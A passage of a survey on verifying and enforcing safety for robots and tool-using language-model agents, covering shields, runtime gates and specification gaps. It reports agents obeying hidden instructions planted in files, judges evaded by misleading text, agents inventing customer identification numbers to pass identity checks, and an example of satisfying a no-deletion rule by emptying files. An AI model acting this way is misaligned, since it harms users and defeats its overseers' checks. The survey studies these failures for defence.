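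Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks, including a version of *Pacman*. Whenever there were enough samples to build a shield, it met the threshold. With fewer samples, the intervals were too wide for any shield to guarantee the threshold. Shields based on single estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the threshold when data were scarce. No amount of data can show that an event never happens, so the method also needs either a list of the possible transitions or a minimum probability for any transition that can occur.

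*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps updating the shield while the agent learns. This creates a conflict between safety and exploration, because the agent may have to go beyond what the shield allows to collect the missing data. Shields are also becoming easier to apply. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes one from a model and a safety property and then hides the forbidden actions from the learner. In a grid world where the agent can slip into lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 left only a few violations, while an unshielded agent kept having them throughout training. (A later section covers shields learned from logs of language-model agents.)

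### Switching to a verified controller

Computing the whole winning region can take too much computation for a complicated machine. Run-time assurance needs only one controller proved safe, which may be slow and clumsy. A fast, unverified controller normally runs the machine, and a decision module hands control to the safe one while there is still time to prevent harm. This design, called the Simplex architecture, has been used in aviation.

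Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, built a programming framework for robots on this idea. The programmer specifies a safe region in which the safe controller can keep the system forever. Every such state belongs to the winning region, but the safe region may be smaller, because a better controller might rescue the system from more states. The decision module checks the state every Δ seconds and applies two rules:

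- If the fast controller is in charge and *any* sequence of actions could take the system out of the safe region within 2Δ, switch to the safe controller.
- If the safe controller is in charge and the system has returned to a smaller inner region, switch back.

The module checks 2Δ ahead because up to Δ may pass before its next check, and up to another Δ before the safe controller acts. The inner region must be small enough that a system starting there cannot leave the safe region within 2Δ under any controller. The proof assumes nothing about the fast controller except which actions it can take, so that controller can be a neural network or a third-party program.

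If the braking robot's top speed is 3 m/s, it can cover at most 0.6 m in 2Δ = 0.2 s. When the robot is moving at that speed, the module must therefore switch once the person is within 2.25 + 0.6 = 2.85 m.

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on a drone that patrols a city. With the fast controller alone, the drone flew between a series of points in 10 seconds but sometimes hit obstacles. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds when switching between the two. A second module made the drone land while it still had enough charge to do so, and a third protected it from faults the researchers had deliberately added to its route planner.

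They then ran the drone in simulation for 104 hours, over about 1,500 km. The fast controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time. Safe controllers took over and averted a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had correctly switched to the safe controller, but the operating system did not run it in time. The theorem assumes that the safe controller runs at least once every Δ seconds, so the crashes don't contradict it. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent these crashes. The tests assumed fixed obstacles at known positions, no wind and accurate estimates of the drone's state.

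### Choosing between worst cases and probabilities

A worst-case guarantee doesn't weaken as the robot makes more trips. It is the better choice if the agent can meet it and still do its job, as the original robot can. The slow robot can meet it only by doing no useful work, and in many systems no strategy is certain to avoid harm.

Sometimes a further assumption about the environment solves the problem. If pedestrians never step out while they can see a robot on the crossing, the slow robot can safely get stuck, and its most permissive shield becomes the same as the original robot's. But the guarantee no longer holds if a pedestrian steps out in front of the robot anyway, for example while looking at a phone.

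A probabilistic guarantee can include such a pedestrian if someone can estimate how common they are. The figure of 0.009 assumes that whether the pedestrian steps out is independent of whether the robot gets stuck. If the pedestrian always stepped out when the robot got stuck, perhaps because people lose patience with a robot that blocks their way, the figure would double to 0.018. People may also change their habits once they learn how the robot behaves, and probabilities estimated from old data would then be wrong.

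One can also assign probabilities to only the well-understood parts of the system. The robot's maker can measure how often it gets stuck, but may have little idea what pedestrians will do. If we keep the 0.2 probability of getting stuck and assume the pedestrian makes the most harmful choice at every step, the risk of a collision is 20% when the robot enters with the pedestrian away, 100% with the pedestrian waiting and 4% with the pedestrian crossing. These figures are much higher than those in the table above, but they hold for any pedestrian who follows the model's rules. They also still show which moment is the safest to enter.

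## Language-model agents that use tools

A language-model agent receives a goal in plain language and pursues it by calling tools, such as programs that read a file, send an email or cancel a booking. After each call, the model reads the result and chooses the next call. Most calls are harmless, but some are irreversible, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

The loop is the same as for a robot, but the agent is much harder to model. Its next action may depend on its whole transcript, which includes every instruction, call and result so far. Transcripts have no maximum length, and two tasks rarely produce the same one. The language model is also far too large for the methods in the section on neural networks, which handle about 1,000 units. Its developer may replace it within months, and a proof about one model wouldn't apply to its successor.

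Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid both problems by analysing only how the tools respond. They place a shield between the model and its tools, and use ordinary logs to compute an upper limit on the probability of irreversible harm during a task. The limit holds for any model behind the shield.

### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

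In predicate abstraction, an engineer chooses a short list of predicates, such as "the agent has write access". A function φ then maps each transcript to the truth values of these predicates, which form the transcript's abstract state. A two-line transcript and a two-hundred-page one have the same abstract state if the same predicates are true after both. With n predicates, there are at most 2ⁿ abstract states.

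The engineer also sorts tool calls into a finite number of types. If the danger of a call depends on one of its arguments, such as the folder it affects, either the type or a predicate must record that argument.

Baheri and Wei's main example is a simulated file system with four predicates:

- The agent is in the protected folder.
- The agent has write access.
- The agent has confirmation for the change it is about to make.
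- The agent has issued a destructive call.

These give 16 abstract states. The agent has six actions (read, change permissions, write, delete, send and halt), so the shield has to permit or forbid each of 16 × 6 = 96 state-action pairs.

An earlier section showed that the joint state must include the agent's memory if the agent's actions depend on it. A language model's memory is its transcript, and φ discards nearly all of it. This is acceptable because the method assumes that the model may choose any permitted action at each step, including the most harmful one, so it doesn't need to predict the model's choices. The predicates only have to contain enough information to predict how the environment will respond.

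### Four assumptions

The guarantee depends on these assumptions:

1. The abstract state and the action determine the probability of each possible next abstract state. The rest of the transcript makes no difference to it.
2. Unsafe states are permanent, so an agent that has caused harm can't leave the unsafe set.
3. The agent can always halt, which hands control to a human and leads to a safe state.
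4. The environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model made it.

The first assumption, called the Markov property, is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose deleting a file is harmless if it has a backup and irreversible otherwise, but the predicates don't record whether it has one. If 99% of the files deleted in the logs had backups, the estimated risk of a deletion is 1%. But a model that deletes only files without backups does harm every time. Averaging probabilities over merged states can hide a violation in this way, which merging states in a finite automaton never does.

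The third assumption would fail for the chemical reactor described earlier, which overheated because its computer did not adjust the valves. It better suits a file system, which usually stays unchanged when an agent stops.

### Confidence sets from logs

For each pair of state and action, the engineer lists every state that could come next, and the logs show how often each one followed. The guarantee no longer holds if the list omits a possible state, though including impossible ones only makes the result more cautious.

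Simple averages from the logs can be biased, because the agent that produced them decided what to try and when to stop. For example, if a call works half the time and an agent repeats it until it works once, the share of successful calls in the log is 69% on average. Baheri and Wei therefore choose a number n for each pair before looking at any logs, and use exactly the first n observations. In the example, setting n = 1 would count only the agent's first attempt, which succeeds half the time.

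Let p̂(s′) be the share of these n observations in which s′ came next. The confidence set contains every probability distribution q over the listed states for which

Σ |q(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ β, where β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ))

Here k is the number of listed next states, R is the number of pairs with more than one listed next state, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one confidence set does not contain the true distribution.

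For example, suppose a call either works or misfires, so k = 2, and it misfired in 12% of n = 4,000 observations. With R = 50 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.062. Moving probability from one outcome to the other changes both terms of the sum, so at most β/2 = 0.031 can move. The true misfire rate could therefore be anywhere from about 8.9% to 15.1%. With 400 observations, the range would be about three times as wide.

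If the logs contain fewer than n observations of a state-action pair, the pair's confidence set contains every distribution over the listed states. An action that no agent has tried in a given state therefore counts as certain to lead to the worst outcome listed for that pair.

### A bound for every model

Let D(s) be the set of actions that the shield permits in state s, and C(s, u) the confidence set for action u. The bound V̄ₖ(s) on the probability of harm within k calls is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if the agent has halted. For all other states,

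V̄₀(s) = 0

V̄ₖ₊₁(s) = max over u in D(s), max over q in C(s, u), of Σ q(s′) V̄ₖ(s′)

This is the probability recursion from the previous section with a second maximum, which picks the most harmful probabilities consistent with the logs. Moving as much probability as β allows from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones gives this maximum.

Baheri and Wei prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V̄ₖ(s) is at least the true risk for every state, every number of calls up to the task's limit, and every controller that makes only permitted calls. They use induction on the number of calls left. A model may use its whole transcript and choose at random, but its risk at each step is an average over permitted actions, so it can't exceed the risk of the riskiest one. Replacing the model therefore leaves the bound unchanged.

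The result also covers further attempts by the model after the shield blocks a call, because a blocked call has no effect on the environment, and the model and its further attempts count as a single controller.

The algorithm builds the shield by first permitting everything, then forbidding one action in one state at a time until the bound is within a chosen limit. It gives priority to forbidding high-risk actions that a competent agent rarely needs. In the worst case it permits only halting, which is always safe. Because the confidence sets don't depend on the shield, the same logs can be used to choose the shield and to certify it.

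### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7 × 7 grid with known probabilities, so they could compute the true risk. The agent must travel between opposite corners without entering a block of nine cells in the middle, and its moves sometimes slip. From 12,000 logged episodes, the method built a shield with a certified risk of 0.072 within 16 moves. The true risk for the worst permitted controller was 0.009, compared with about 1 without a shield. They then drew 100 more sets of logs of the same size and built a new shield from each. The true risk never exceeded the certified risk.

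The certified risk of 0.072 is eight times the true risk, and much of this gap comes from limited data. With 120,000 episodes, the certified risk of the same shield fell to 0.023. Using only the first n observations also made the shield forbid half of all state-action pairs, rather than the quarter it would have forbidden with all the data.

In the file system, the agent's task is to make an authorised change in the protected folder after obtaining confirmation. It can do harm in two ways: by giving itself write access before confirmation and then changing something, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a scripted agent that did neither. This table compares five shields built from them:

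| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with the worst controller | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| treats estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| certified only for the scripted agent | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| forbids any pair seen fewer than 10 times | none given | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

The first shield gave the harmful outcomes a probability of zero because they never appeared in the logs. It then certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversarial controller caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's shield treated the same gaps in the data as unknown risks and forbade only about four of the 96 pairs.

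They then put language models behind this shield without changing it. The models were three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run with and without randomness in its choices. Together with the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, which ran 150 episodes each. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something harmful. The table shows the scripted agent and the models run without randomness:

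| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Successful without shield | Successful with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

One of the two smaller models did even worse with randomness and was unsafe in 84.7% of episodes without the shield. With the shield, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm. The largest model caused harm only when a file contained the hidden instruction, which it followed in 31 of 39 cases.

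The shield made the 3-billion-parameter model more successful. That model tended to give itself write access too early. When the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again, it often completed the confirmation step it had skipped. The smallest model always began with the same forbidden call and never completed the task.

All three models are small and much weaker than the leading models of 2026. The same bound would apply to a stronger model if the theorem's assumptions held. But a stronger model might find ways to do harm that the predicates don't record, and these tests can't show whether it would.

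### Checking the Markov assumption

If the predicates are sufficient, the next abstract state should depend only on the current one and the action. Baheri and Wei tested whether it also depended on the previous state, for each state-action pair that appeared often enough in the logs. They found no such dependence in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the predicate about confirmation, four of seven pairs failed the test, because the previous state now held information that the current one lacked.

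The test can show that a list of predicates is inadequate, but not that it is adequate. It covers only pairs that appear in the logs, so it would miss a problem with an action that the agent that produced the logs never took. It would also miss a dependence on something that happened ten calls earlier if neither the current state nor the previous one reflects it.

If the history has a small effect, the bound can allow for it. Suppose that, for the same abstract state and action, the distributions of the next state after any two histories differ by at most η, measured in the same way as β. The bound then rises by at most Tη/2 for a task of T calls. For ten calls and η = 0.02, this adds up to 0.1, which is more than the certified risk of 0.072 on the grid.

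### What a gate can enforce

A shield decides from the current abstract state, so the predicates must already contain whatever a rule needs to remember. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which rules one can enforce at all by checking each call before it happens. The running example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- Never email personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list.
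- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to the same recipient in one day.
- Send nothing after the user has revoked access.

A gate is a program that reads the tool calls made so far and the next proposed call, then allows or blocks the proposed call. Ray requires the gate to prevent every violation and never interfere with an agent that follows the rules. If the gate has perfect information about each call, it can enforce a safety property if and only if an automaton can recognise the histories that have no bad prefix.

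In one half of the proof, the gate uses the automaton as a monitor and blocks any call that leads to a bad state. For the other half, suppose a rule forbids some infinite run that has no bad prefix. At every point in that run, the agent could still go on to obey the rule, so the gate has to allow the next call, and therefore allows the whole forbidden run.

The gate can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually confirmed". When the agent proposes a payment, the gate can't block it, because the agent may be about to confirm it. If no confirmation follows, the gate can't reverse the payment. A mechanism that held each payment until its confirmation arrived could enforce the rule. The gate can enforce a related safety property, "no second payment until the first is confirmed", by blocking the second payment.

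### Rules about amounts and recipients

The monitor for revoked access in an earlier section needed only three states. A daily limit needs more, because amounts and recipients have no fixed list of values. Ray's automata can therefore store data and keep a running total for each recipient and day. If the limit is $500 and the agent has already sent Ana $450 today, the gate allows another transfer of $40 but blocks one of $60. The gate needs a trusted clock to determine when the day ends.

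A rule that can never block anything probably contains a mistake, so one might want to check such rules for this before deploying them. Ray proves that whether the rules can ever block anything is undecidable if they may use two counters that can go up and down and that the automaton can test for zero, since two such counters can simulate any computer program. The gate would still work, because it needs only one step of the automaton to decide on the next call.

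The question becomes decidable if the rules are restricted so that totals never decrease and the automaton compares them only with constants. This class includes spending limits, revoked access and "log in before reading records", but not spending limits that refunds can restore, because those totals can decrease. The analysis needs only finitely many values, since all totals above the limit have the same effect. It also needs to follow only one recipient, since the rule never compares one recipient's total with another's. These two simplifications put the problem in PSPACE, which means an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the length of the rules, though it may take exponential time.

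### Gates that rely on a fallible judge

The rule about personal information is harder to apply because someone has to decide whether an email contains any. Developers often use another language model as the judge. In one of Ray's tests, 23 such judges rated 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones. When the judges were calibrated to miss less than 5% of malicious instructions, every judge blocked everything. With a target of 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of the malicious instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. Adding short misleading text to the malicious instructions raised the share missed by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges tested.

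Blocking can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent in a simulated workplace and found that a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes. But the gate intervened in 78% of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 25% to 18%. In a second comparison over 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Records of an agent without a gate therefore generally can't show how well a gate would work. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem because it covers every way a model might respond to a block.

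### ProbGuard, AgentSpec and Soteria

Three systems for language-model agents differ in what they treat as the state and when they check it.

| System | State | Check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The history so far and the proposed action | Whether the conditions of a rule are true | Stop, ask the user, make the model reconsider or take a set action |
| ProbGuard | True-or-false facts about agent and environment | Whether the estimated probability of staying safe is high enough | Warn the agent or halt it |
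| Soteria | All tool calls so far, with their inputs and results | Whether every path of a plan obeys the rules, then whether each call does | Repair the plan, or block the call and point to the remaining steps |

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, conditions and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, if the recipient isn't a family member, the agent must ask the user. In tests on risky programming tasks, the rules caught over 90% of unsafe programs. The researchers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless. In simulated household tasks, the rules prevented every hazardous action, while success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, the researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, they caught 87% of risky programs and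 prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

AgentSpec acts only when a rule's conditions are already true, which may be too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. It bases the estimate on how often one abstract state led to another in past runs. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. In one model, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard normally adds one imaginary observation of every transition that could occur, so that it doesn't treat unseen transitions as impossible.

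In household tests, warnings that ProbGuard added to the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. ProbGuard also monitored Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation with a threshold that raised no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds with stricter thresholds. In one scenario, a threshold of 0.3 gave only 0.01 seconds' warning. Each driving model came from 30 runs, far fewer than its formal accuracy guarantee requires.

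ProbGuard's probabilities combine how the agent tends to act with how the environment responds, so they may become inaccurate when a developer replaces the model. Baheri and Wei separate the two by estimating a distribution for each action. Their bound still holds after the model is replaced, but it is more pessimistic because it assumes the agent takes the worst permitted action, even if the model would rarely do so.

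*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a plan before the agent makes any calls. The model writes the plan as a transition system in which conditions select the next step. The program verifier Dafny then tries to prove that every path obeys the rules and that the plan can't get stuck. For example, an airline allows a cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only after a check that the passenger hasn't flown yet. One plan looked up the booking, checked its age and cancelled it. Dafny would reject this plan because it doesn't check whether the passenger has flown, and the model would have to repair it. Soteria also checks each call just before it happens, since the model may depart from its plan or Dafny may fail to verify the plan.

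In tests with four models on 207 tasks in airline service, retail and file handling, Soteria recorded no violations. With AgentSpec, 46.5% to 93% of tasks had no violations, depending on the model and the type of task. Soteria's result is partly due to its blocking calls with the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected some of these formulas while reviewing the results.

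The improvement in completed tasks is more informative. Compared with the best alternative for each model and type of task, Soteria raised the share of tasks completed without a violation by 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 88% of airline tasks, up from 56%, but still only 18.6% of the long file-handling tasks. The verified plans alone did not make the agents safe. When the researchers kept the plans but removed the check before each call, one model broke rules 12 times in 50 airline tasks and another broke them 22 times.

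Plans also help with rules that a gate can't enforce. In the file-handling tasks, an agent that writes a file must later read it back. Dafny can confirm that every successful path of a plan includes this step, and Soteria checks for unfinished duties when the agent reports that it has finished. This works because the end of the task serves as a deadline.

### Safe actions and completed tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much less encouraging results from simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A verifier intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. In many of the violations, an agent invented a customer's identification number to get past a required identity check. After the verifier intervened, agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost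 none of the harder shop tasks. The checks also more than doubled the amount of text the models processed.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which covers 38 studies, calls this the most consequential result in the literature on enforcement. It concludes that blocking individual actions isn't enough, because an agent may look for another unsafe route to the same goal. It recommends rules about whole plans, checks that identifiers are genuine, and help finding a safe alternative.

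However, the experiment's design probably contributed to the low figure. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with 9 or 20 billion parameters. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the last one anyway, so the verifier was not a gate in Ray's sense. The 94% is also ambiguous, since the paper describes it once as a share of actions and once as a share of episodes in which the verifier stepped in.

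In other experiments, blocking helped agents finish their tasks, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter model behind Baheri and Wei's shield. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports another case, in which short programs checked each call against a database. The checks raised both safety and success by stopping errors that would have made the task impossible. Soteria does much of what the survey recommends. One of its airline rules requires a refund amount to come from an earlier lookup of the booking, and a similar rule could cover a customer's identification number.

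### Translating requirements into formal rules

All these methods depend on translating a policy from ordinary language into predicates or formulas. Language models can do this, but their translations may look correct and mean something else. The survey cites a benchmark called Planetarium, where models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for such problems. GPT-4o wrote valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best model with special training reached 34.2%. A verifier that used an incorrect translation could prove a plan safe under a rule that nobody intended.

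These figures don't describe current models well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) found that newer models usually translated informal goals for testing video games correctly, although subtle errors remained. People can also check the translations. For Soteria, He and colleagues had a model draft the rules and then compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24 to 41 formulas, some of which still needed correcting later.

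The survey rates the evidence for its nine main claims with GRADE, a scale from medical research. Seven receive the lowest rating, "very low", which means that larger studies would probably find substantially different figures. These include the 5% for safe and correct tasks and the 24.8% to 34.2% for translations, because each comes from a single benchmark. The survey may also have missed relevant work, since a repeat search in September 2026 found ten studies that met its criteria and existed at the time of the first search but were not among the 38.

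## What the environment model and the specification leave out

A reachability proof shows that no run of a model enters the unsafe set. To conclude that the people at a real crossing are safe, we have to add four premises:

1. The model includes everything the environment can do.
2. The model represents the agent's perception correctly.
3. The unsafe set contains every harm that matters.
4. The running system matches the verified one.

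The proof gives no evidence for any of its assumptions. If one is false, the robot can hit somebody even though the proof contains no mistake.

### Too many behaviours or too few

Formal verification first succeeded with hardware and low-level software, where the environment is fairly easy to model. For example, a device driver, the program that operates a printer or a disk, exchanges a known set of signals with the rest of the computer. Seshia and colleagues explain that the modeller can let such an environment behave in any way that satisfies a few constraints. The model may then include behaviours that never occur, but this seldom causes trouble.

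The same approach probably would not work for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. An environment model that permits almost any behavior would also produce so many false alarms that the results would be useless.

The crossing shows what can go wrong in each direction. The original robot is safe only because the pedestrian always waits at the kerb for at least one step. A child might run straight into the road instead. If the model includes such children, the system can reach the unsafe state in two steps:

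(far, away) → (near, away) → (cross, crossing)

A robot can be proved safe and still hit a pedestrian at a crossing if the environment model leaves out something the pedestrian might do. The most cautious model lets the pedestrian move from any state to any other, but the check then rejects every robot that ever enters the crossing, including robots that would never hit anyone on a real street.

Seshia and colleagues suggest looking for assumptions that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it runs. For the crossing, one such assumption is that nobody outside the robot's view can reach the road within one step. If a step lasts 2 seconds and a child runs at 5 m/s, the robot needs a clear view of 10 m in every direction from which a child could come. If a parked van blocks the view, the robot waits, often when nobody is behind the van. Seshia and colleagues accept this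 kind of unnecessary caution. They would like the weakest assumption that guarantees safety, but expect that designers may need a stronger one that the system can check efficiently.

The check also has to detect a violated assumption early enough for the robot to respond. A monitor for the assumption "children never run into the road" would detect a violation only when the child was already in front of the robot.

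Designers can't write a monitor for a danger they haven't thought of, but comparing observations with the model's predictions can partly make up for this. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the plan of a British research programme, includes this comparison as an extra layer of defence. Suppose a robot's model leaves out ice. If the robot brakes and slows down less than the model's equations allow, the software can detect that the model is wrong, even though the designers never considered ice. By then, however, the robot may be too close to an obstacle to stop in time.

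### Proving only what the agent chooses

In *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014) avoid most of the work of modelling the environment by leaving its behaviour almost unrestricted. They prove a weaker claim, that the agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe.

The method applies to agents programmed with explicit beliefs and goals. A typical rule is "if the goal is to drive at the speed limit and the agent believes it can accelerate, accelerate". A separate layer of software turns sensor readings into beliefs such as "the gap is safe". The researchers read this layer's code to find every belief it could produce. Whenever the agent acts, the model checker tries all combinations of these beliefs, whether or not they make sense together.

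In temporal logic, the usual requirement is G ¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with G B ¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that". They paraphrase this as the agent never believing that something bad happens. The paraphrase is slightly weaker than the formula, because an agent with no belief either way would satisfy the paraphrase but not the formula.

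One of their case studies is a cruise control agent, which tries to drive at the speed limit without getting too close to the car in front. In 2011, Loos and colleagues had proved that cars following certain rules never collide. One of these rules is to accelerate only if the gap is safe. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursues goals and responds to the driver's pedals, and wanted to show that these additions don't make it break the rule. The property is

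G(accelerate → B safe)

The property to be proved is that the agent accelerates only if it believes the gap is safe. The agent can receive the beliefs that the gap is safe, that the car is at the speed limit, that the driver is accelerating, and that the driver is braking. The model checker tried all combinations of these, including those in which the driver accelerates and brakes at once. It proved the property after exploring 7,127 states, which took just under seven minutes on a laptop. For an agent that also changes lanes, it proved that the car moves into a lane only if the agent believes this is safe, after exploring 8,366 states in 23 minutes.

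The result doesn't show that the gap is safe. A car would pass even if its radar always reported an empty road or its formula for the safe gap were wrong. The formula printed in the paper omits the distance the car covers at its present speed before it reacts. For the two cars at 20 m/s in the section on unsafe conditions, it gives a minimum gap of 26.5 m instead of 56.5 m. This is probably a misprint, but the check would succeed with either formula, because the model checker uses only the belief "safe" and not the software's calculation of it. The property also doesn't require the car to brake when the gap becomes unsafe.

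In return, the assumptions about the world become easy to see. In another case study, a robot searches a grid of squares for a person buried in rubble. The model checker proves that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, Dennis and colleagues have to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. Without the last assumption, this conclusion doesn't follow, because the person could move to a square the robot has already searched. In a detailed simulation of the rubble, that assumption might have stayed hidden in the code.

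Allowing every combination of inputs can make the check slow. For another agent, which had to fly a satellite to its place in a formation, the check covered 33 states and took 12 seconds when no thruster could fail. When three thrusters could fail, a similar check covered 16,609 states and took 79 minutes. But checking every combination revealed situations that earlier tests had missed, such as a report of a broken thruster arriving after the agent had already abandoned the manoeuvre. The researchers then added rules for these situations.

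### Perception without a definition of "pedestrian"

A complete proof about a robot with a camera would start from the image. Seshia and colleagues ask how to specify software that distinguishes people from other objects, and consider that this may be impossible.

To a computer, a camera image is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A pedestrian may be carrying an umbrella, sitting in a wheelchair or standing half hidden behind a van, and each changes the numbers differently. A formula that could always tell from these numbers whether a pedestrian was present would itself be a pedestrian detector, and we would need another specification to check it. The image may not even contain enough information to tell, since a person and a life-size photograph of a person on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels.

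The best reply is to specify the whole system instead of the detector, as in the earlier example of a minimum distance from every object. We can then work out from that requirement how accurate the perception has to be. For example, the braking robot always stops at least 0.45 m before the crossing, so it stays safe if its sensor overstates the distance by up to 0.45 m.

Compositional verification splits the problem here into two parts. A proof shows that the robot is safe as long as the error in the sensor's distance readings stays within 0.45 m. Tests compare those readings with measured distances to estimate how often the error is larger. Neither part needs a definition of a pedestrian in pixels, although the people who run the tests must still recognise pedestrians.

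Tests provide only limited evidence for such a bound. If the error stays within the limit in 30,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it exceeds the limit in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 readings. For a robot that takes ten readings per second, the error could still exceed the limit about once every 17 minutes.

A second sensor can help, because two components that each fail independently with probability 1/n fail together with probability 1/n² (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*). Two sensors that each fail once in 10,000 readings would then fail together once in 100 million readings, or about once in 116 days of continuous operation at ten readings per second. But fog can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, so the failures may not be independent.

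A wider margin also helps the robot recover from a bad reading. With accurate readings, it has at least two chances to start braking between 3 m, where it should brake, and 2.25 m, the latest point at which it must. If it braked from 3.9 m instead, it would have at least five. But whatever caused one bad reading may well cause another a tenth of a second later.

Random tests are even weaker evidence if someone is trying to deceive the system. Seshia and colleagues note that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a learned classifier give the wrong answer. A detector that passes every ordinary test might still fail whenever an attacker chooses.

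### Harms that the specification omits

Suppose the specification forbids an agent from deleting any file in a protected folder, and a user asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent could replace every file in the folder with an empty one of the same name. The proof that the agent never deletes a protected file would still be correct, but the files' contents would be gone.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Forbidding deletion protects the contents well enough in ordinary use, but an agent that searches hard for ways to reach its goal is more likely to find the cases where it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be very accurate if the agent is good at planning.

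A specification is hardest to make accurate when it involves a broad idea such as harm. The robot and car cases in earlier sections were difficult even though the harm was physical. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient and the world. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, but this requires a reliable way to find out what a neural network believes. A chatbot has no list of beliefs that a model checker can read, unlike the agents that Dennis and colleagues checked.

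The most convincing reply is that many useful specifications don't need a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues include among their examples a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A specification can also be stricter than necessary. Forbidding all changes to the protected folder would stop the agent from emptying the files but would also prevent useful edits.

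AI systems could also help find omissions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to generate cases where two candidate specifications differ. In the example, an AI system could compare "no file is deleted" with "no file loses its contents" and show the user a file that has been emptied but not deleted. The user would still have to decide which rule to adopt, and translating it into logic can introduce new errors, as the previous section showed.

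### The system that actually runs

Even with a perfect model and specification, a proof may not describe what the machine actually does. For example, many proofs treat the numbers in a neural network as exact, but a computer rounds them, so these proofs don't strictly apply to the real program. A verifier can account for this by adding a bound on the rounding error to its other over-approximations. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that rounding makes such proofs irrelevant therefore seems too strong.

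The system may also change after the proof. Seshia and colleagues point out that if an agent keeps learning while in use, verification must either allow for all future changes or be repeated as they happen.

Attackers can also exploit the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues report that some formally verified systems have been hacked through the physical properties of their chips. For example, a program can sometimes change data in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. A proof about the software wouldn't cover this attack, because in the proof's model, data change only when a program writes to them.

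Work on both software and hardware can narrow the gap between the model and the real system. Dennis and colleagues ran their model checker on the agent's actual program rather than a simplified copy, so no errors could arise from translating the program into a model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a proposal to build systems from simple hardware components, each with its own proof and a way to reveal tampering.

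There is also practical evidence that verified software can withstand attacks. Ammann cites a project by the US defence research agency DARPA in which formally verified components, including seL4, a small operating system kernel, held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that can carry a crew.
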